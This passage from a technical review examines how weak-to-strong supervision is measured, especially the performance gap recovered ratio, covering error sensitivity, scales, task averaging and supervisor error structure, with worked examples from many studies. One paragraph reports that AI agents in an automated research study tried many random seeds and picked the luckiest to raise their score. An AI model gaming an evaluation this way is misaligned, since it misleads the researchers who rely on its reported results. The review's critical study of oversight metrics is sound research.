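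Some jumps remain even with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures, the probability assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that better metrics remove only some irregular trends.

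With only a few model sizes, it can be impossible to tell a jump from a steep but smooth rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. A common measure of suddenness divides the total rise, 85 points, by the median step between neighbouring models, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below the threshold for a sudden ability in the analysis that the survey criticises, even though the last step is 70 points. Only testing more models between the last two would show whether the rise is gradual.

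Random differences between training runs can also create jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size can split into two groups, one that learns a task and one that doesn't. As size increases, the share of successful runs changes gradually, but a single series of models may show either a smooth trend or a sudden jump. This was also true with continuous scores.

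For example, suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four sizes, and a developer trains one model of each. There is a 23% chance that only the largest succeeds, which would look like an ability that appears at that size. There is also a 25% chance that some model fails although a smaller one succeeded. The developer could get a different result by repeating the series and changing only the random seeds.

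### Predicting the next model

A stronger test of a trend is to fit it on small models and predict a larger one. Wu and Wei did this 72 times, using at least the three smallest models of a family to predict the next size up. Their size law's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

That figure needs a baseline, because neighbouring models often have similar errors. The simplest is to assume no change, so that the next model has the same error as the largest one already measured. Wu and Wei compared the methods by how often the prediction came within 25% of the measured error:

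| Method | Within 25% |
|---|---|
| Size law | 72% |
| No change | 49% |
| Straight line through the two largest models | 43% |
| Straight line through all models in the fit | 18% |

The size law outperforms a prediction of no change by 24 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 39 points. The interval is wide because many predictions share models and tasks. Both straight-line fits of the error itself against log size do worse than predicting no change. They don't account for each equal step in size reducing error by less than the one before, and if extended far enough they predict an error below zero.

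This test is easy to pass when the trend is shallow. A baseline that predicts no change from the previous model comes within 25% whenever the next model has at least 80% of the previous model's error. With the truth exponent of 0.216, this holds whenever the next model is at most 2.8 times as large, and every step between neighbouring Qwen2.5 models from 3B upwards is smaller than that. If the truth errors lay exactly on the fitted line, the baseline would therefore pass at each of these steps.

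Predicting several sizes ahead is harder. Wu and Wei fitted the law on the three smallest Qwen2.5 models only, for 11 combinations of probe and task, and counted predictions within 0.02 of the measured error:

| Predicted model | Size relative to 3B | Size law | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 times | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 4.8 times | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 11 times | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 24 times | 73% | 18% |

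The two methods do equally well at 7B, but the size law is clearly better for larger models, which is the best evidence that the trend continues past the models used to fit it. For 32B and 72B together, the law's advantage is 45 points, though the interval runs from 9 to 77. Much of the law's success seems to come from the logarithmic scale. A line fitted to the log error of only the 1.5B and 3B models was within 0.02 in 59% of these 22 cases, compared with 68% for the size law and 14% for a straight line fitted to the error itself.

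The fixed margin of 0.02 becomes more lenient as errors shrink. On general harm, the fitted error at 72B is about 0.009, so any prediction between 0 and 0.029 would count as correct. Predicting the whole learning curve, which includes the larger errors at small label budgets, was much harder. For 32B and 72B, the laws' predictions came within 0.02 in 39% of 214 cases, compared with 9% for predictions that assumed no change.

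The choice of formula matters more for predicting larger models than for describing those already measured. Wu and Wei examined 45 cases in which a developer could reach a target error either by collecting more labels or by moving to the next larger model, and one option cost at least twice as much as the other. Their laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33 cases. Two formulas borrowed from research on pretraining loss, fitted to the same data, did so in 17 and 20 cases. A simple rule of moving to the larger model once the current learning curve had flattened gave the cheaper option in 26.

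Other measurements may not be as predictable as those on these six datasets. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, went up and down, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend. They related accuracy to pretraining loss, which usually gives a more regular trend than parameter count because it also reflects how long a model has trained. But loss depends on the text used to measure it. In their comparison of two training datasets, measuring loss on different text changed which dataset seemed to produce better results on a question-answering task.

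A law can also fail at the sizes it was fitted to when applied to models trained differently. Wu and Wei applied the laws from the Qwen2.5 base models to the post-trained Instruct versions. The predicted error was too high in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. When they fitted the size law to the Instruct models, it predicted the error at the next size to within 0.02 in all four cases, while assuming no change was that accurate in two. A developer who wants to forecast how well a probe will work on a deployed model therefore needs smaller models with the same kind of post-training.

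## How performance gap recovered depends on the weak supervisor's accuracy

Performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, so it depends on the supervisor's accuracy as well as on what the student learned. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, a tiny difference in any of the three scores can change PGR greatly.

### The original experiments

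Burns and colleagues introduced PGR using base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move, chatbot preference data, and 22 language datasets. They converted each language dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%.

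On the language datasets, the small model trained on correct labels for half of the examples and then labelled the other half for the large model. These labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes", so they also showed the supervisor's confidence.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model sizes, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) also depended on the supervisor. On the language datasets, PGR rose with both student and supervisor size and was above 0.20 even with very weak supervisors. On chess, PGR fell as the student grew. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.40 when the two models were close in size. On chatbot preferences, it almost never exceeded 0.20, even when the models were close in size. A researcher who had tested only chess would have concluded that larger models learn worse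 from flawed labels.

The training method can also change how PGR varies with model size. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. On chess, they used the supervisor to train a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the student. This also raised PGR, mainly for the larger students.

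PGR also depends on when training stops. If the student is much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rises and then falls as it starts copying the supervisor's mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping at the best score on correct labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the final model, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call using correct labels this way cheating, because the method is supposed to work where nobody has them. On chatbot preferences, accuracy typically kept improving when the two models were close in size. A fixed training time can therefore reduce accuracy more for larger students, which would flatten or reverse a trend with student size.

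### Later replications

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets and measuring all three scores as AUROC. The student beat its supervisor on 21 datasets. On the other four, all three models scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. One of them is OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to know nearly all the answers, so a surface cue may reveal the labels.

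This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to OpenAI's models, but one pair of models can't show a trend with size. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, in which the term made little difference at these model sizes.

Guo and Yang (2024) got less consistent results in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They tested four pairs of models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families on four datasets, and had the models write out their answers. On a dataset of ethical judgements, plain training on the weak labels left the student less accurate than its supervisor in all four pairs.

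### How small errors move the ratio

Write w for the weak supervisor's score, s for the student's and c for the ceiling. If one score changes and the other two stay fixed, PGR changes at these rates:

dPGR/ds = 1 / (c − w)

dPGR/dw = (s − c) / (c − w)²

dPGR/dc = −(s − w) / (c − w)²

An error of 0.01 in the student's score moves PGR by 0.03 when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 0.30, and by 0.20 when the gap is 0.05. Raising the supervisor's score or the ceiling normally lowers PGR, because a better supervisor leaves the student less to gain and a higher ceiling leaves it more to recover. If the student scores halfway between the supervisor and the ceiling, an error of 0.01 in either of their scores has half the effect of the same error in the student's score, moving PGR by 0.017 with the wider gap and 0.10 with the narrower one.

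The three rates add up to zero, so a flaw that adds the same amount to all three scores cancels out, whatever the gap. But if a flaw affects only one of the three models, its effect grows as the gap narrows.

An experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the gap matters. The method keeps only the answers that the supervisor gives consistently, has the trained student answer the discarded questions, and then trains the strong model again on both sets. The experiment used GSM8K arithmetic problems and two pairs of models.

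| | Llama 3, 8B supervising 70B | DeepSeek, 7B supervising 67B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.8% | 48.4% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% | 75.7% |
| Student, plain training | 75.2% | 62.4% |
| Student, new method | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Gain in PGR | 1.13 | 0.39 |

The method improved the DeepSeek student's accuracy more, but that student's PGR rose only a third as much because the gap was about five times as wide. Each result for the new method is the best of many settings (24 for Llama 3), selected on the same test questions used to report it. Selecting this way inflates accuracy slightly but can inflate PGR a lot when the gap is only 5.6 points.

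Two research groups ran almost the same experiment, with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B on SciQ science questions, and both supervisors scored 83.8%. Shi and colleagues report 88.6% for the student and 93.5% for the ceiling, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports 88.1% and 93.4%. The students differ by half a point, and their PGRs are 0.49 and 0.45. Differences of a few hundredths between model sizes are therefore weak evidence of a trend on this task.

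If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of PGR is approximately

SE(PGR) = √( SE(s)² + (1 − PGR)² · SE(w)² + PGR² · SE(c)² ) / (c − w)

This noise can grow with model size. Suppose a researcher always uses the next smaller model as the supervisor, and four sizes trained on correct labels score 0.70, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.91. The gaps between adjacent sizes are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04. An error of 0.01 in the student's score changes PGR by 0.10 for the smallest student but by 0.25 for the largest.

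### What a better supervisor changes

The rate for w assumes that the student's score stays the same when the supervisor improves. Consider two hypothetical students with a ceiling of 0.90. One recovers 60% of the gap under any supervisor, so its score rises with the supervisor's. The other scores 0.03 below the ceiling under any supervisor.

| Supervisor | Gap | Score of the 60% student | Its PGR | Score of the other student | Its PGR |
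|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The second student performs equally well under every supervisor, but its PGR falls from 0.90 to 0.40, so a falling PGR doesn't mean that the student is getting worse. Nor does a constant PGR mean that the supervisor makes no difference, since the first student's PGR never changes even though its score depends heavily on its supervisor.

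Real students can behave differently from both. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, trained the final layer of the image classifier AlexNet for different lengths of time to get supervisors of different accuracy. All of them labelled images for the same strong vision model, whose ceiling was 0.74. PGR was high when the supervisor came close to this ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. The student's shortfall from the ceiling therefore shrank faster than the gap did. (Longer training may also change which mistakes the supervisor makes, which could affect the student separately.)

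In theory, a student's score should depend on its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a bound on the student's error from the supervisor's error and how far the student's predictions depart from the supervisor's. A student that closely imitates a poor supervisor can't be much better than the supervisor. This is only a bound, so it doesn't predict how much a particular student will gain from a better supervisor.

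If the student gains k points for every extra point of supervisor accuracy, PGR rises when k is greater than 1 − PGR and falls when k is smaller. At a PGR of 0.60, for example, the student must gain more than 0.40 points per supervisor point for PGR to rise. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers a test of this condition on three datasets, because it trained Qwen-14B with labels from GPT-2 and then from the more accurate Qwen-1.8B.

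| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Student's gain per supervisor point | Gain needed for constant PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7%, then 83.8% | 77.9%, then 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.46, then 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2%, then 79.1% | 72.0%, then 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21, then 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| BoolQ | 64.9%, then 78.9% | 65.9%, then 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.04, then 0.18 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

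On SciQ and CosmosQA, the student recovers almost the same share of the gap under both supervisors, even though its accuracy rises by about 10 points. On BoolQ, PGR more than quadruples, but the student is only one point above its first supervisor and two points above its second. The close agreement on SciQ may be partly luck. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of PGR on SciQ would be about 0.06 with GPT-2 and 0.13 with Qwen-1.8B. These errors would be somewhat smaller if the same questions tend to be hard for all three models, because the shared variation partly cancels.

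There is no standard correction for supervisor accuracy. A better supervisor raised PGR for Liu and Alahi's vision model and for the chess students that Burns and colleagues trained, but left it unchanged on two of the three language datasets. A comparison of student sizes should therefore use the same supervisor for every student, rather than a larger supervisor for larger students.

### A ceiling that rises with the student

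Larger students usually have higher ceilings, so the gap usually widens with student size even when the supervisor stays the same. When Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise two vision models, the stronger student improved on its supervisor by almost twice as much as the weaker one but had a lower PGR.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's score | Ceiling | Gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
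| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 0.42 |

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on SciQ. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor and plain training, Qwen-7B reached 87.3% and Qwen-14B 88.6%, but PGR fell from 0.56 to 0.49 because the ceiling rose from 90.0% to 93.5%. Whether the larger model "learns better from flawed labels" therefore depends on the measure. It gave more correct answers after the same supervision, but recovered a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling.

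The ceiling also depends on the training method. For some of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on correct labels in two ways. Training all of a model's parameters gave an average accuracy of 82%, while training a linear probe on its final activations gave 72%. If a supervisor had 60% accuracy and its student had 68%, PGR would be 0.36 with the first ceiling and 0.67 with the second.

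Other studies define the ceiling differently. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses a version of the ratio called "reasoning gap recovered". The student learns from a weak model's written reasoning, and the ceiling is the same strong model after reinforcement learning. The ratio can exceed 1 if imitation works better than reinforcement learning. It measures how well imitation can replace reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, so it isn't comparable with a PGR whose ceiling comes from fine-tuning on correct labels.

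If a new training step could help any strong model, the ceiling run should include it too. On the chatbot data, Burns and colleagues first trained the strong models, including the ceiling model, to predict the text of the conversations without the preference labels. This step raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even with the higher ceiling. Comparing the improved student with the old ceiling would have exaggerated the benefit.

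### Accuracy and error give different ratios

PGR doesn't change if every score is multiplied by the same number or shifted by the same amount, so accuracy and error rate give the same PGR. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR with excess risk, which is a model's error minus the lowest error any model could achieve. This also gives the same PGR as accuracy if error is the share of wrong answers.

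Measuring performance on a nonlinear scale changes PGR. If the supervisor's accuracy is 0.80, the student's is 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.95, the student has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.15, so PGR is 0.67. If performance is measured by the logarithm of the error instead, PGR is only 0.50, because the student halves the supervisor's error once, from 0.20 to 0.10, while the ceiling halves it twice, to 0.05.

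The choice can reverse a trend with student size. In this example, the same supervisor trains a small and a large student:

| Student | Supervisor | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR in accuracy | PGR in log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

PGR rises with size when computed from accuracy but falls when computed from log error, because the large model's ceiling is close to perfect, where each further point of accuracy removes a bigger share of the remaining mistakes. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, PGR on SciQ is flat when computed from accuracy, but in log error it rises from 0.28 with the GPT-2 supervisor to 0.34 with Qwen-1.8B. EleutherAI uses AUROC, so its values can't be compared directly with PGRs based on accuracy.

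### Averages over tasks

Researchers usually test several tasks and average the PGRs. Because each ratio has its own gap, one task with a tiny gap can outweigh all the others. The results that Guo and Yang report for plain training include two cases with almost the same PGR:

| Supervisor, student and task | Supervisor | Student's score | Ceiling | Student minus supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
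| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, ethics | 0.790 | 0.605 | 0.865 | −0.185 | −2.44 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.126 | −0.024 | −2.43 |

The first student scored 18.5 points below its supervisor, and the second scored only 2.4 points below. Both count equally in an average of performance gap recovered because the second student had a gap of only one point to recover.

Guo and Yang give 14 valid PGRs for plain training, and the conclusion depends on how one summarises them. The mean is −0.38, which suggests that students usually do much worse than their supervisors. The median is 0.20, which suggests a modest success. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives −0.11. Removing just the GSM8K case in the table would raise the mean to −0.22.

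Burns and colleagues use the median over their language datasets, which a single extreme ratio can't distort. But it hides how bad the failures are. Five of Guo and Yang's 14 values are negative, and the median would be the same if those students had done far worse. Dividing total gain by total gap gives more weight to tasks with wide gaps, where the ratio is more reliable, but a few such tasks can determine the result. Showing every task's scores beside the summary avoids relying on any one of these choices.

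### Values that are undefined, negative or above 1

If the supervisor scores exactly as well as the ceiling, PGR is undefined because its denominator is zero. If the supervisor scores higher, PGR is misleading because it is positive when the student does worse than the supervisor and negative when the student does better. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Guo and Yang's Mistral 7B supervisor scored 0.894, while the ceiling, Llama 3 8B trained on correct labels, scored 0.891. A student that scored 0.866 would have a PGR of about 9, although it did worse than both. Another student, trained only on labels that the supervisor was sure of, scored 0.900 and beat both models, but its PGR would be −2. Guo and Yang rightly mark such cases as invalid.

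When the ceiling is above the supervisor, a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor, though the size of the PGR again depends on the gap. This is a real result and should stay in the analysis. Omitting such values, or setting them to zero, would make weak-to-strong training look more reliable than it is. One of EleutherAI's graphs, which shows probes trained on the weak labels, omits some extremely low PGRs. EleutherAI notes this in its text, but a reader who looked only at the graph would get too favourable an impression.

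Excluding saturated datasets, as EleutherAI did, is reasonable for a single pair of models, but it can change the mix of tasks when comparing sizes. Larger supervisors reach near-perfect scores on more datasets, so if each pair has its own exclusions, the average for large models will cover harder tasks than the average for small ones. Using only tasks with a usable gap at every size prevents this, although it discards more data.

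A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling, which can happen by chance. Shi and colleagues tested DeepSeek models on 500 competition mathematics problems and then on a larger test set. For one student the results were:

| Test set | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 problems | 11.4% | 21.2% | 19.6% | 1.20 |
| Larger set | 9.3% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 0.99 |

Of the 13 students they tested this way, seven had a PGR above 1 on the small set and three did on the larger one. They conclude that 500 problems are enough for a reliable PGR. That is reasonable for accuracy, which never differs by much more than two points between the two sets, but PGR differs by up to 24 points.

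The three remaining cases may reflect a low ceiling. Shi and colleagues used extensively post-trained models as supervisors, and the students learned from their step-by-step solutions. The ceiling model was trained only on the dataset's own solutions, which may be less useful as training text. If so, "ceiling" is a misleading name, because it is the result of one training method rather than the best the model can do.

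PGR can also fall between 0 and 1 when fine-tuning on weak labels has made the strong model worse. In some of the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same strong model without fine-tuning. Suppose the strong model scores 0.70 before fine-tuning, the supervisor 0.55, the student 0.65 and the ceiling 0.85. PGR is 0.33, which looks like a partial success, but training on the weak labels lowered the model's score by five points. The strong model's score before fine-tuning is therefore a useful fourth number to report.

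### Reporting the scores behind the ratio

Readers can detect most of these problems if a study reports the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's scores along with PGR. They can then recalculate the ratio on another scale, spot small gaps and see whether a trend comes from the student or the ceiling.

An interval for PGR should reflect uncertainty in all three scores. A simple method is to draw test items at random with replacement, score all three models on the same draw, calculate PGR, and repeat this a few thousand times. Using the same items accounts for easy or hard draws that shift all three scores together. Resampling items doesn't capture variation between training runs, so the supervisor, student and ceiling also need several runs each. If the interval for the gap between supervisor and ceiling includes zero, the interval for PGR has no finite limits, and it's better to report the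 difference between student and supervisor.

Researchers can also choose pairs of models with a wide gap before looking at the students' results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, did this with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, partly because their scores were far apart and partly because the supervisor did better than guessing. The researchers then asked AI agents to invent training methods that raise PGR. On chatbot preferences, the best human-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97.

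A high PGR for one pair doesn't predict the benefit for another. One of the agents' methods had a PGR of 0.78 in the original setting. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with different preference data, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and picked the luckiest. A final test on data not used in the search is therefore as important for PGR as for choosing a probe's layer.

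When labelled data is scarce, it may be more practical to measure whether the weak supervisor helps at all. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes the outperforming ratio, which divides the excess risk of a strong model trained directly on the few available correct labels by that of the weak-to-strong student. If the first is 0.15 and the second is 0.10, the ratio is 1.5, so weak supervision helped. A ratio below 1 means training the strong model directly would have been better. This measure doesn't need a ceiling, but it depends on how many correct labels are available, so that number has to be the same at every model size.

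The best design for a claim about size is a grid in which every supervisor trains every student. Burns and colleagues used one, so they could see that PGR on chess rises with the supervisor's size and falls with the student's. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) varied the supervisor much more finely, with 28 smaller language models supervising Qwen-7B and 150 small models supervising one strong model of molecules. Each experiment used only one student, so its results show how the student's error depends on the supervisor but not how that dependence changes with student size.

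With a full grid, a researcher can plot each student's score against the supervisor's accuracy and mark that student's ceiling. If a larger student's curve is above a smaller student's at every supervisor accuracy, the larger student gets more from the same labels, regardless of its PGR. If its curve is also closer to its ceiling, its PGR in accuracy will usually be higher too. If the curves cross, no single PGR can rank the two students.

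## Supervisors with the same accuracy and different errors

Students can learn very different things from two equally accurate supervisors, but plotting each student's score against its supervisor's accuracy treats those supervisors as interchangeable. Suppose two supervisors each label 80% of statements correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second mislabels every statement about medicine, a fifth of the total, and no others. If a student in effect pools the labels of nine similar statements, the majority of the first supervisor's labels is wrong only 2% of the time. On medical statements, all nine of the second supervisor's labels are wrong, so pooling more doesn't help.

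A student can repeat this second kind of mistake only if its features distinguish medical statements from the rest. To a student without such features, the errors in a fifth of the labels look random, and the correct rule still fits the majority. Larger models usually have more features, so they may copy systematic errors that smaller ones do not.

### The errors a student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula for a simple student, a linear model on fixed features that minimises the average squared error. Training it amounts to a projection, which keeps the part of the labels that a weighted sum of the features can produce and discards the rest. The supervisor's error e splits into the same two parts:

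supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Pe is the part of the error that lies in the student's features, and Qe is the rest, which the student discards. A is the error that remains even with correct labels, because the features can't fully express the target. The student therefore has lower error than its supervisor exactly when ‖Qe‖² is larger than A.

In Li and Cai's example, the floor is 2 and the supervisor's error of 5 consists of two parts, 4 and 1. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if only the smaller part lies in its features, and 2 + 4 = 6 if only the larger part does. A larger student whose features include both parts has a floor of 0 but copies the supervisor's whole error, so the same formula gives 0 + 5 = 5.

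| Part of the error in the small student's features | Supervisor | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The supervisor's error is 5 in both rows, but the larger student does worse in the first row and better in the second. As the student gets larger, PGR falls from 0.67 to 0 in the first row and rises from −0.33 to 0 in the second.

The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models. Fine-tuning a whole network is nonlinear, and even a linear student no longer fits the theory if a researcher retunes its settings for each set of labels. A penalty on large weights also changes the result, because correct labels may no longer be the best ones to train on. Li and Cai illustrate this with a learner that halves every label. If the right answer is 1, the learner predicts 0.5 when trained on the correct label and 1 when trained on a wrong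 label of 2.

All their experiments use synthetic data. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, so a fresh copy of the student trained on the first student's answers should make the same mistakes as the first. One result with real language models does fit this prediction. EleutherAI tried two rounds of such relabelling with Llama 3 8B, and performance did not consistently improve.

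### How the supervisor became weak

Researchers can produce a supervisor with 80% accuracy in several ways, which lead to different errors.

| Method | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Flip correct labels at random | Unrelated to the input, so they mostly average out |
| Train on few labels | Depend on which examples the supervisor happened to see, but stay the same once it is trained |
| Use a smaller model | Concentrated where its features are too crude |
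| Train on biased data | Follow a shortcut, such as judging a bird by the background |

Training on few labels can turn random noise into a systematic error. The supervisor fits some of the noise in its own training labels and then reproduces the resulting pattern in every label it gives. *Discrepancies are Virtue* works out how much of this error a linear student inherits when both models have features good enough for the task:

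student's error / supervisor's error = (k + (s/N)(w − k)) / w

Here w and s are the numbers of dimensions that the supervisor's and the student's useful features occupy, k measures their overlap, and N is the number of weak labels. With w = 200, s = 100 and N = 10,000, the student keeps 6% of the supervisor's error if k = 10 and 46% if k = 90. More weak labels reduce only the part of this error that comes from outside the overlap, so even with unlimited labels the student would keep 5% and 45%.

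The paper tested this with five ResNet image models, each of which supervised a CLIP model in estimating people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. PGR tended to be higher when the supervisor's features overlapped less with the student's. It also rose when the researchers added random noise to the training labels. A study that weakens its supervisors with noise may therefore report more successful generalisation than one that uses smaller models, even with the same student.

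*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a simple example of a supervisor with poor features. The supervisor's only useful feature is a mixture of the correct label and noise, and its error is 0.40. Of this, 0.16 varies with the correct label and 0.24 with the noise. The student has a clean feature for the label, so it copies the part of the error that varies with the label and ends up with an error of 0.16. During training, it matches the supervisor's labels almost perfectly, noise included, but the memorised noise has almost no effect on its predictions for new examples. Close agreement with the supervisor's labels in training is therefore poor evidence that a student will repeat the supervisor's mistakes on new examples.

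The paper turns this idea into a measure of how much the student's features can express that the supervisor's can't. Computing it requires activations but no correct labels. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in tests on five language datasets, with 52 language models in all, and on three tasks about molecules. The supervisor's size predicted this error less reliably. Some supervisors with 64-number activations produced better students than others with 128, probably because those supervisors had trained for longer. The measure has four adjustable settings, which makes a good fit easier to obtain, so a test with fixed settings on a new student would be more convincing.

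Biased training data is a further complication. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study it in theory and on images. In one of their datasets, the background usually reveals the type of bird, but a minority of pictures break the pattern. Their theory predicts that a student with enough weak labels beats its supervisor whenever the minority share is the same in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures the supervisor labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail however many labels it gets.

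In one case, the minority share is 0.4 in the supervisor's training data and 0.1 in the pictures it labels for the student, while the test data is balanced. If the two models represent the shortcut in unrelated ways, the error from the shortcut is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the supervisor and (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for the student. When the two groups of pictures look different enough, the student's extra error from the shortcut is larger than the error it removes by averaging out noise.

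Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with five pretrained image models, training only the final layer. With supervisors trained on balanced data, the student's gain grew as the unlabelled images became more balanced. With supervisors trained on biased data, the gain was positive when the unlabelled images were equally biased and shrank as they became more balanced. Balancing the unlabelled data can therefore make weak-to-strong training seem less effective when the supervisor was trained on biased data.

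They could recover much of the lost accuracy by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. This helped in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and kinds of bias. When the supervisor was biased, this selection tended to remove minority examples, which brought the remaining mix closer to the supervisor's own training data, as the theory would suggest. They did not test language models.

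### Mistakes that supervisor and student share

Models from one family usually learn from similar text, so a supervisor and a student may make the same mistakes. The weak labels would then reinforce mistakes the student was already likely to make. If models closer in size share more mistakes, a small student would gain less from a small supervisor than a large student would, and the gain would seem to grow with student size.

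Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

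Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1B to 3B parameters with three students of 7B to 9B and tested them on 15 language tasks. The more similar the supervisor and student were on a task, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that difference weakens the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explains about 12% of the remaining variance. The link is statistically significant, but it may not be causal, because nobody has yet made two models less similar without also changing their abilities.

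The supervisor may also pass on knowledge that the student lacks. These are the average accuracies over all pairs and tasks:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Ceiling (strong model trained on correct labels) | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and ceiling model combined | 89.2% |

The last row is Goel and colleagues' estimate of the accuracy a student could reach if it also used all of the supervisor's knowledge. These averages give a PGR of 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. As evidence that knowledge transfers from supervisor to student, they report that the student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the tasks have only two possible answers, and a second ceiling model trained with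 a different random seed would probably also get some of these questions right. Its score on them would be a useful baseline.

Shared mistakes could also distort comparisons in which the supervisor and student grow together. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. As both models grow, the student could therefore have less to learn from its supervisor, and the gain could shrink even if larger students were just as good at learning from flawed labels.

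### The outperforming ratio

A student can recover much of the gap and still be worse than the same model trained directly on the few correct labels available. The outperforming ratio, which is the directly trained model's error divided by the student's, is then below 1. The formulas in *Discrepancies are Virtue* give these results for 300 correct labels, 10,000 weak labels and the dimensions used above, with errors in units of the label noise:

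| Overlap | Supervisor | Student | Directly trained model | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

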